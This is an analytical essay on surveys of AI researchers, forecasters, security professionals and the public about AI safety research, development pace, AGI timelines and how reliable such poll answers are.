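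The question measures demand for safety research relative to its current level, which changes over time. Between 2016 and 2024, governments founded AI safety institutes and companies began publishing safety frameworks. A researcher who said "more" in 2024 was probably asking for a higher level of safety research than one who said it in 2016, unless the 2024 researcher thought that work on making AI more capable had grown faster than safety work.

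Like the questions in the public polls on research, this one didn't specify a budget or who would pay. Respondents also didn't have to say what should get less priority so that safety research could get more. For many, it might have been their own work, since most AI researchers do not specialise in safety. Their support therefore means a little more than the public's, but only if they thought about the trade-off.

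### What they counted as safety research

Before answering, respondents read a definition. Safety research meant any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving what the systems can do. It did not include safety gains that come anyway from more capable systems. AI Impacts then gave examples:

- making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret
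- research on long-term existential risks
- formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified
- methods for finding and reducing bias
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

This is broad enough that a researcher who cared only about biased hiring software could sincerely answer "much more", and so could one who cared only about extinction. The policy example hardly concerns risk. In 2023 the organisers showed the bias example to a random half of respondents, and it made no difference to the results. That suggests respondents were answering about safety research in general rather than any single example.

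Other questions in the same survey came closer to alignment research, which is much narrower. Respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that if a system's goal leaves out something people care about, the system will often push that thing to an extreme, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then judged the problem in three ways.

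| Question about Russell's problem, 2023 | Higher | Middle | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important is it? | 54% very important, or among the most important in the field | 32% moderately important | 14% not important, or not real |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | 57% harder | 30% as hard | 13% easier |
| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? | 31% more valuable | 39% as valuable | 30% less valuable |

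Most respondents thought the problem was important, but fewer than a third thought working on it was more valuable than working on other things. Some may have considered it important but doubted that anyone could make progress on such a hard problem, or thought it too early to try. The respondents answered in 2023, when few AI systems could act on their own for long.

The 31% doesn't contradict the 70% who wanted more safety research, because someone could think that alignment deserves the same effort as other problems in AI and still believe that it gets much less. But the 70% can't be read as support for putting alignment ahead of the rest of the field. A government that wanted to follow researchers' wishes would have good grounds to fund a broad programme that included interpretability, misuse and bias as well as alignment, but much weaker grounds to spend the whole budget on loss of control.

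Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still want more safety research. In 2023, 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people) were more likely than bad ones. If 70% of the same population wanted more safety research, at least 38% were optimists who wanted more of it. Grace and colleagues offer a likely reason: 48% of the optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more.

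### Who replied

Non-response bias is the main threat to these results. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and AI Impacts says it was somewhat higher than 15% in 2016. The fall since 2023 is slightly smaller than it looks, because AI Impacts excluded bounced addresses from its 2023 calculation. Including them would give 14%.

By a rough calculation, the majority in the 2024 result would disappear only if non-respondents were at least 24 points less supportive of more safety research than respondents. With a 10% response rate, the 72% of respondents who wanted more safety research make up about 7% of everyone invited. For most invited researchers to want it, at least 48% of non-respondents would have to agree.

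The evidence from 2023 makes such a gap unlikely. AI Impacts accepts that people from the AI safety community are probably more likely to take part. It also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people, and 10.3% said that the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, about 67% of the remaining respondents would also want more.

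Among other precautions against this bias, the organisers paid people to take part. They first tested this in a 2023 pilot, offering payment to one random group of 1,003 authors but not to another, and afterwards decided to pay everyone. Senior researchers still took part less often. Authors with more than 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, but those who did reply were about as likely as other respondents to see a serious chance of an extremely bad outcome.

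Results can shift a great deal without such precautions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard University. Its question on extinction was adapted from one by AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to come, which probably explains much of the difference. The wording and answer format had also changed, and more than two years had passed.

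The more serious gap in the AI Impacts sample is in where people work. According to Portfolio, the organisers believe that researchers at the companies building the most advanced models are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds names. Binding standards would also affect these researchers' work most. In 2024 the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people they had invited by mistake.

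### Why open and closed questions disagree

When the UCL team asked researchers for their greatest worry, only about 3% named existential risk. In AI Impacts' 2024 wave, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of power. The two results could both be right, because a researcher can give such an outcome a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

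Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI is certain to spread misinformation and has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. If a pollster asked for their single greatest worry, all 100 might say "misinformation" and none "extinction". If the pollster instead asked for the probability of extinction, the median answer would be 10%. The open question measures which worry comes first, while the closed one measures how seriously people take a worry the pollster has chosen.

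The two surveys' results are closer when AI Impacts asks about several worries together. In 2024 it gave researchers a list of scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. For false information such as deepfakes, 83% said "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 77% said the same for the manipulation of public opinion. For two scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. Present harms came first in both surveys, but a large minority of researchers also took loss of control seriously.

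In October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers both kinds of question. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. When they had to name the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use, 28.2% chose economic and political effects, and fewer chose alignment problems. So responses depend on how many answers people may give, as well as on whether they see a list. They also depend on the period asked about, since people may consider a danger likely this century without finding it pressing this decade.

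Answers to an open question depend on what respondents have been reading, and researchers have to sort them into categories afterwards. "Losing control of AI" might count as existential risk in one scheme and as a separate worry in another. A closed question can give respondents an idea they would not have had themselves, and Scientific American reported this objection to AI Impacts' extinction question. AI Impacts tried three versions of that question in 2023 and found medians of 5%, 5% and 10%, which shows that small changes of wording made little difference. But all three versions mentioned extinction, so the experiment could not measure the effect of mentioning it.

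The samples differ as well. According to AI Impacts, the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, and the team apparently excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts made the comparison while defending its own work, but a low response rate is still a weakness.

Researchers' priorities matter more to a funder choosing between topics, while their estimates of how likely a disaster is matter more to a legislature deciding whether to guard against one. People often guard against risks that aren't their greatest worry, as most homeowners do when they insure against fire.

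### Faster or slower

Researchers agree much less about the speed of AI development than about safety research. AI Impacts asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 38% chose a faster rate, 27% the current one and 35% a slower one. In 2024, the figures were 34%, 29% and 34%. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

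By contrast, 77% of Americans in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. The polls were almost two years apart, and AI Impacts' respondents came from many countries, so this wide gap may overstate the disagreement.

AI Impacts told the researchers to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing a race doesn't explain their answers. Even without that concern, which is the objection to slowing down that David Sacks and Ted Cruz press hardest, only about a third of researchers preferred a slower rate. The others may have put more weight on the benefits of AI, or doubted that extra time would make it safer.

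The 2024 answers also show that many researchers want more safety research but not slower progress. If 72% wanted more safety research and 34% wanted slower progress, at least 38% wanted the research without the slowdown. A politician who cites researchers' support for safety work as support for a pause would misrepresent many of them.

Opinion may have moved since then. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40% of researchers wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, a total of about 55%, compared with AI Impacts' 34%. A quarter wanted to keep the current pace. The interviews took place from 1 to 9 October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses at OpenAI, which could well have changed people's minds. But Cybernews interviewed only 103 people and asked a different question about a narrower set of models. Repeating AI Impacts' question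 would be a much better test of whether opinion has moved.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research, while only 17% said "not much" or "hardly at all". This gives some support to those who think that public alarm reflects ignorance of the technology. But 70% wanted more safety research, so at least a quarter of researchers must have held both views, which are compatible because people can fear the wrong things while real risks still deserve more work.

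Researchers who agree that a risk is serious can still disagree on the remedy. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI that can do AI research and might then speed up its own development. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at leading AI companies took the possibility of explosive growth more seriously than academics did.

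The interviewees most often worried about concentrated power and rapid progress out of public view. They suggested different remedies, and some explained why particular measures might do more harm than the problem. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common each position is, but they help explain how researchers could share a worry and still oppose one another's proposals.

### Responsibility and professional rules

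*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study that surveyed 272 experts from several countries in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks and said who was most vulnerable to them and who was most responsible for addressing them. AI Impacts' questions about research and pace don't show who researchers think should make AI safe.

The Delphi panel's experts gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable. This fits the UCL survey, in which two-thirds of researchers held the creators of AI systems responsible for the effects. The panel also wanted outside bodies to act, so its members don't seem content to leave safety to the companies.

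That still isn't support for binding standards, because an expert could hold governments and standards bodies responsible but prefer research funding or voluntary standards to a law. Showing that support would have required asking the panel to choose between voluntary and mandatory measures.

The panel's members had reason to want something stronger than the current arrangements. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. "Catastrophic" included financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so these figures can't be compared with AI Impacts' estimates for extinction. The five risks that the panel expected to do the most severe harm included "competitive dynamics". If companies cut corners because their rivals do, rules that apply to all of them address the problem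 more directly than separate promises.

Researchers can also regulate one another through professional ethics. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found strong support for having machine learning institutions review research before publication. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military work, especially on logistics.

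Such norms bind people only if somebody can enforce them. A conference can reject a paper, and an employer can block its release or dismiss its author. But AI researchers generally don't need a licence, so a professional body can't stop them from working the way a medical regulator can stop a doctor. Review before publication has also probably become less effective since 2019, because the leading companies now publish less at conferences. A company can release a powerful model without submitting a paper.

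In the same survey, researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. Few Americans in Navigator's poll chose an international organisation. The two surveys asked different questions, but researchers would probably be more likely than American voters to support an international regulator.

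### National security professionals

If falling behind China would be as dangerous as Cruz says, people who have spent their careers in defence and intelligence would be among the first to notice. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 of them about AI, including former under secretaries in the US government and retired senior officers.

IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national security practitioners and policymakers surveyed judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. The question is demanding because it weighs the danger against the goal that opponents of regulation value most. The respondents can be expected to understand strategic competition, since *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think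 About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes them as people responsible for national security.

The headline, however, combines people who put the risk above their limit with people who put it exactly at their limit. The first group should want something to change, but the second could still accept the present course, with no room for further risk. It is hard to say whether most respondents thought the pursuit of leadership had already become too dangerous without knowing how many were in each group.

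The result also doesn't show which measures they would support. Someone who thinks the risk is too high might want mandatory testing, an agreement with China, or better security at AI companies. Some might prefer to move faster if they thought a Chinese lead would make a catastrophe more likely.

The survey also had only 111 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so a narrow majority in the survey could be a minority in the profession. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, supported the project. That doesn't make the answers false, but another organisation should repeat the question before anyone treats the result as the view of the national security establishment.

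### Letters and interviews from inside AI companies

The best-known evidence about staff at the leading AI companies is an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that more than 1,250 AI researchers had signed it, including employees and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta AI. The letter warned that governments, industry and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, and that the tools for doing so did not yet exist.

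Unlike a survey, a letter has no sample or response rate, so its signatories don't represent a wider group. People who disagreed, had doubts or never saw the letter can't be told apart, because none of them signed. People could only accept or reject a text that somebody else had written, and signing was public. Some employees may have stayed silent to protect their jobs, while others may have signed because their colleagues had.

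The number of signatures is therefore hard to interpret. AI Impacts sent its 2024 survey to almost 20,000 addresses. Even if all 1,250 signatories had been on that list, they would be about 6% of it. The letter does not show that most AI researchers want to slow down, or that those who didn't sign disagree.

It does show that a substantial number of knowledgeable people, many of whom earn their living from AI, signed a public warning. That counts against the idea that only outsiders worry. The text is also more cautious than some of the coverage suggests. Information Age describes the warning as begging the US government to slow development, but in the passage it quotes, the signatories request the ability to slow development, which an engineer could want while opposing a slowdown now.

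The nonprofit Palisade Research has released 12 of the 22 video interviews it recorded with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought Amodei's call for a slower pace did not go far enough, because companies could stop on their own without waiting for one another.

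Palisade says its interviewees are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, those who agreed tended to have something they wanted to say, and safety team members are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her, which is a bias in the opposite direction.

None of this shows what share of employees at the leading companies would accept binding standards. AI Impacts' methods would suit that question well. An independent pollster could invite all technical staff, describe the subject only in general terms and promise anonymity. It could then ask them to choose between voluntary commitments, mandatory safety tests and a licensing scheme. If the companies refused to share staff lists, the pollster could compile its own from published papers and public profiles, though it would miss many employees who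 have neither.

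## How does agreement on measures compare with disagreement about timelines?

About seven in ten AI researchers want society to give safety research more priority, yet their timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability) differ by decades. This contrast seems to support the central idea of anticipatory governance, that people can prepare for a technology without agreeing on when it will arrive, but it partly reflects how surveys ask about the two subjects, and the agreement weakens when the measures are specific.

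### How far apart the forecasts are

In 2023 AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. It asked some researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, and their combined forecast gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their forecast gave that a 10% chance by 2037 and did not reach 50% until 2116. In the 2024 wave, the 50% date for HLMI moved five years earlier, to 2042.

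The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The panel defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If so, experts expected that agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

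That question is about what panellists will say, which could differ from when the technology actually arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded an earlier report after critics objected that it had presented answers to a similar question as ordinary probabilities, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field of extinction risk, gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Those roles include a good deal of manual work, which the institute's definition leaves out, although that definition requires higher-quality work. Selection probably explains much of the 17-year gap, because someone who expects AGI in 2090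 has less reason to make a career of AI safety.

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose dates have moved both ways within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly and acknowledged that their original method had "huge weaknesses", including uncertainty about how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it could replace engineers.

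In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as the estimate implied at under 4%. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

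Depending on the survey, the American public appears to expect advanced AI either sooner or later than experts do. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, the median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The survey did not define any of these three terms, so respondents could have had very different systems in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute asked more precisely when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

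| Who and when | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, AIMS, 2023 | AGI, undefined | 2025 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's best researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | AI that can automate over 90% of 2025 roles | 2033 |
| AI researchers, 2024 wave | HLMI | 2042 |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
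| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts, same panel | Same event | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation automatable | 2116 |

### What the 69-year gap says about the answers

Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, or almost every one. The forecast date for full automation should therefore be about the same as the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

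Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. They note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents also had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated, before they reached the question on full automation. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all occupations.

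Forecasts also depended on the question's format. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half estimated the probability for fixed numbers of years. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years (2040), and the second put it at 34 years (2057). The organisers assigned the formats at random, so differences between the two groups of people can't plausibly account for the gap.

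The 2047 forecast is a compromise between two question formats whose answers differ by 17 years, not a date that researchers have worked out and hold firmly. Some of the apparent disagreement between surveys must also come from their wording.

Experts still disagree about timelines when they all answer the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which is on the list. If the proof holds up, and if joint work with a person counts, AI solved one of the problems about 14 years before the survey's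 cutoff.

Researchers have some idea of how much they disagree about when HLMI will arrive. When Grace and colleagues asked them how far their own view was from a typical colleague's, 44% reported little disagreement, 46% a moderate amount, and 10% a lot.

### Why a percentage can't be compared with a range of dates

Surveys have mostly asked people whether they support a measure, while asking them to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Asking only about support hides differences in how much people want, so some of the contrast between agreement on measures and disagreement about timelines would appear even if people were equally divided on both. Suppose everyone in a survey wanted more money for safety research, but the increase they wanted ranged from 10% to 1,000%. They would all agree that spending should rise, but their answers about how much would vary as widely as any of the forecasts.

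AI Impacts used five-point scales for several questions in 2023, which allows a fairer comparison. In the table below, the middle answer counts as 0, each step up adds 1 and each step down subtracts 1. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average.

| Question, 2023 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| How much priority should safety research have, compared with now? | +0.94 | 0.99 |
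| How valuable is it to work on Russell's alignment problem today, compared with other problems in AI? | +0.02 | 1.06 |
| What speed of AI progress would make you most optimistic? | +0.15 | 1.15 |

By this measure, researchers differ almost as much about the priority of safety research as they do about alignment work and the speed of progress, two topics on which the field looks split. There seems to be more consensus on safety research because the average answer is nearly a full step above the middle of the scale. Most researchers agree that it should get more priority, but they disagree about how much more. The comparison is rough, since a step from "more" to "much more" may not mean the same as a step from "somewhat faster" to "much faster".

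Forecast dates can also be turned into a yes-or-no question, such as whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is more likely than not by 2040. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast of researchers who gave years puts the odds at exactly even, while the combined forecast of those who gave probabilities puts them well below even. With a cutoff of 2060, both forecasts would put the odds above even.

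The summit survey's organisers reported how many attendees gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by particular years, which shows how the size of the majority changes with the year.

| Is AGI more likely than not by the end of… | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0% | 100% |
| 2030 | 22% | 78% |
| 2035 | 73% | 27% |
| 2045 | 100% | 0% |

How much these 59 people appear to agree about timelines depends on the year a pollster asks about. If the question were about 2030, more than three-quarters would agree that AGI would probably come later. If it were about 2033, the median date, they would split roughly in half. In 2023, 70% of researchers wanted more safety research, but this doesn't show that they agreed more about research than about timelines, because a question about dates could also produce 70% agreement with a suitable cutoff.

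### The argument for acting on any timeline

Even if the comparison is flawed, people with different timelines may have good reason to support the same measure. A testing regime needs a law, trained staff and methods that work, all of which take years. If advanced AI arrives before they are ready, later spending can't make up for the lost time, whereas a government that starts too early can cut the budget or rewrite the rules. On this argument, even a modest chance of early arrival justifies starting.

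A simple example shows how modest. Suppose a testing regime takes four years to build. A government could start in 2027 and have it ready in 2031, or wait for better evidence, start in 2032 and have it ready in 2036. Starting early costs an extra $5 billion, because officials will have to redo much of the work later. If advanced AI arrives between 2031 and 2036, having the regime in place prevents $100 billion of damage on average. Someone who sees a 10% chance of arrival in that period would calculate:

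Expected benefit of starting early = 0.10 × $100 billion = $10 billion

That is twice the extra cost. Starting early would be worthwhile for anyone who put the chance above 5%, so a person who says 10% and a person who says 60% should both support it, even though their forecasts differ widely.

People who expect AGI late may also worry about harm from less capable systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. The expert panel also forecast an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, in that case, a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, which together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts therefore seem to expect serious harm before AGI.

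Policymakers may also have little warning. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated that if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, there would be an 18% chance of matching the progress made from 2018 to 2024 in only two years. The report says that uncertainty about such acceleration creates "extreme planning challenges" for policymakers.

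Waiting for forecasters to agree would be a poor plan in any case. AI researchers' combined forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier in the roughly 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A legislature that changed its plans with each new forecast would have trouble passing a bill.

### Where timelines still decide

The two people in the example agree because the measure is cheap compared with the damage it prevents. If starting early cost $50 billion instead, perhaps because it delayed useful products, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of arrival between 2031 and 2036 exceeded 50%. The person who said 60% would then support starting early, and the person who said 10% would oppose it. People with different timelines should therefore agree most on cheap measures, such as research funding, and least on expensive ones, such as a long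 pause.

The $100 billion was also an assumption. If the regime prevented only $20 billion of damage, the person who said 10% would expect a $2 billion benefit at a cost of $5 billion. Anyone free to choose the size of the disaster could also use the argument to justify almost anything, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 trillion is also an expected loss of $10 billion. A case for early action needs evidence that the measure works, which no survey of timelines provides.

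Very short timelines count against slow measures. In the example, someone certain that advanced AI would arrive in 2029 would see no benefit in a regime that was ready in 2031. Long research programmes have the same problem. A programme that ran from 2027 to 2037 would have more than a 75% chance of finishing before AGI, going by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. But Lifland and colleagues' forecasts imply a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive at least nine years before the programme ends.

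Lifland and colleagues conclude from their forecast that companies should pause or substantially slow the most advanced development, ideally across the whole industry, and that an international agreement should follow. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 might agree that AI could be disastrous but still prefer to spend the next decade training researchers. They would all give the same answer to a pollster who asked whether society should do more about AI safety.

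AI might speed up safety research, so that ten years of work took three. Some people at the summit thought automated alignment research was a workable strategy, while others doubted that it was more than building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. If the optimists are right, funding research makes sense even on a short timeline, but otherwise more money for slow research could lead a government to believe it had prepared when it had not.

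### Is the agreement broad only because "more research" is vague?

Another possible explanation is that nearly everyone can support "more safety research" because the phrase is vague and saying yes requires nothing of them. Each respondent can imagine the research they like best, funded by somebody else. If so, we can infer little from the agreement about whether people with different timelines would support the same programme.

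Support for more safety research can weaken when people have to weigh it against other work. The majority disappeared when researchers had to compare work on Russell's alignment problem with other work in AI. The summit's attendees, who care a great deal about AI safety, could each choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth, behind advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States. They may have thought technical work was already better resourced than the others, or that a shortage of talent was holding it back more than a shortage of money.

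The question's vagueness may have inflated support for safety research in every wave of the survey, but it can't by itself explain the rise since 2016. The question was just as vague then and committed respondents to just as little, and slightly under half of researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Respondents could also have chosen "about the same" without committing to anything more.

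The 2023 experiment with the bias example is harder to interpret. Adding this popular example did not raise support, as it should have if people wanted more safety research only when their favourite topic was listed. But the result would be the same if respondents had barely taken in the examples and were just reacting to the word "safety".

People can agree on measures in more detail than a survey question gives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) grew out of research proposals in the *International AI Safety Report* and other frameworks. Its organisers sent a draft to a steering committee and to everyone at the conference, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The contributors included dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers, and people from governments and civil society. They had to accept a text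 about particular kinds of research, which takes more thought than choosing "much more" in a survey.

This is still weak evidence about the wider field. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on AI safety, and a process designed to record "points of broad consensus" tends to leave out disagreements. People can also endorse a list of research priorities without saying which should lose funding if money runs short.

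### Does support vary with a person's own timeline?

If David Sacks is right that fear of an imminent catastrophe drives the demand for action, support for these measures should be much higher among people with short timelines and should rise when forecasters predict earlier dates for advanced AI.

The surveys of AI researchers don't show the second pattern. Between 2016 and 2022, the share who wanted more priority for safety research rose by 19 points, but the expected date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060, and the date for full automation got later by more than 25 years. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, but support rose by only two points. In 2024, the date moved another five years earlier and support rose another two points. Something other than the expected date must have changed researchers' minds before 2022. These comparisons are between whole groups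 whose members changed from wave to wave, so they can't show whether individuals with short timelines are more supportive.

The summit survey compares individual attendees' timelines with their spending preferences. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. Yet 73% of all respondents wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Timelines may therefore have more effect on which risks people want to address than on whether they want to act. The survey had only 59 respondents, most of them already worried about AI, and some may have assumed a fixed budget in which more money for one cause meant less for another.

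Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were worried about automated AI research, but they disagreed about whether it would lead to explosive growth. This also suggests that people can agree about a danger while disagreeing about its speed, at least within a small, carefully chosen group.

Existing data allow a much better test. Grace and colleagues don't break down support for safety research by timeline in their paper, but they have published the anonymised answers. In 2023, 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents gave usable dates for HLMI and 1,329 answered the question on safety research. If the organisers assigned the two questions independently, about 820 people answered both. An analyst could split them into halves with earlier and later dates, separately for each form of the timeline question so that differences in wording didn't affect who counted as early. With about 410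 people in each half, the analysis would have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference in support.

Such a comparison would cover only researchers, and only the question about research. For binding standards, a pollster would need to ask the same people when they expect a clearly defined level of AI and whether they would accept a particular rule at a stated cost. The AIMS survey did part of this in 2023. It asked Americans when they expected AGI, and 69% supported a six-month pause. But it did not define AGI, so people who gave the same date may have been expecting quite different things.

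## Do poll answers express settled opinions?

Someone who tells a pollster that AI companies should meet safety standards may have held that view for years or formed it while reading the question, and the percentages don't show which. Political scientists have two well-known explanations of how people answer questions they have hardly thought about, and polls on AI offer a partial test of both.

### Random answers and passing thoughts

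In the late 1950s, researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, usually about two years apart. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

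Converse did not think that the rest had changed their minds. If opinions drifted gradually, an answer from two years ago should predict today's answer better than one from four years ago, but the two predicted it about equally well. That pattern fits a public with two groups, one whose opinions never change and one that answers at random. The fit was almost perfect on a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity. It was slightly worse on other questions, probably because a few people really had changed sides.

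The size of the first group follows from the 13 in 20. If *s* is the share of people with firm opinions, all of them repeat their answer, and half of everyone else does so by chance:

s + (1 − s) ÷ 2 = 13 ÷ 20, so s = 0.3

By this calculation, about three in ten people had a firm opinion on a typical question, and the others had no real opinion (a "non-attitude"). People who had brought up a subject unprompted gave much steadier answers about it.

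John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) that most people have several conflicting opinions on an issue and answer from whichever "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side, come to mind. Recent news and the questionnaire itself influence which ones those are. In one older study Zaller and Feldman cite, a man could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, because he thought the rich were undeserving but also resented people who refused to work.

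When interviewers in 1980 repeated questions after six months, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Question order also affected answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the country, but the figure was 73% among people who had first been asked about letting American reporters into Russia.

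Suppose seven in ten of the reasons a woman remembers for and against AI rules favour them. When polled, she thinks of three at random and answers with the side that most of them support. If the pollster's question supplies some of the three, her answer can change a good deal.

| Arguments in the question | Chance that she supports the rules |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| One in favour | 91% |
| One on each side | 70% |
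| One against | 49% |

Her stored reasons are the same in every row. Even when the question includes no arguments, she would give the same answer on two occasions only about 66% of the time. If everyone were like her, both polls would show 78% support, even though about a third of people had changed their answer.

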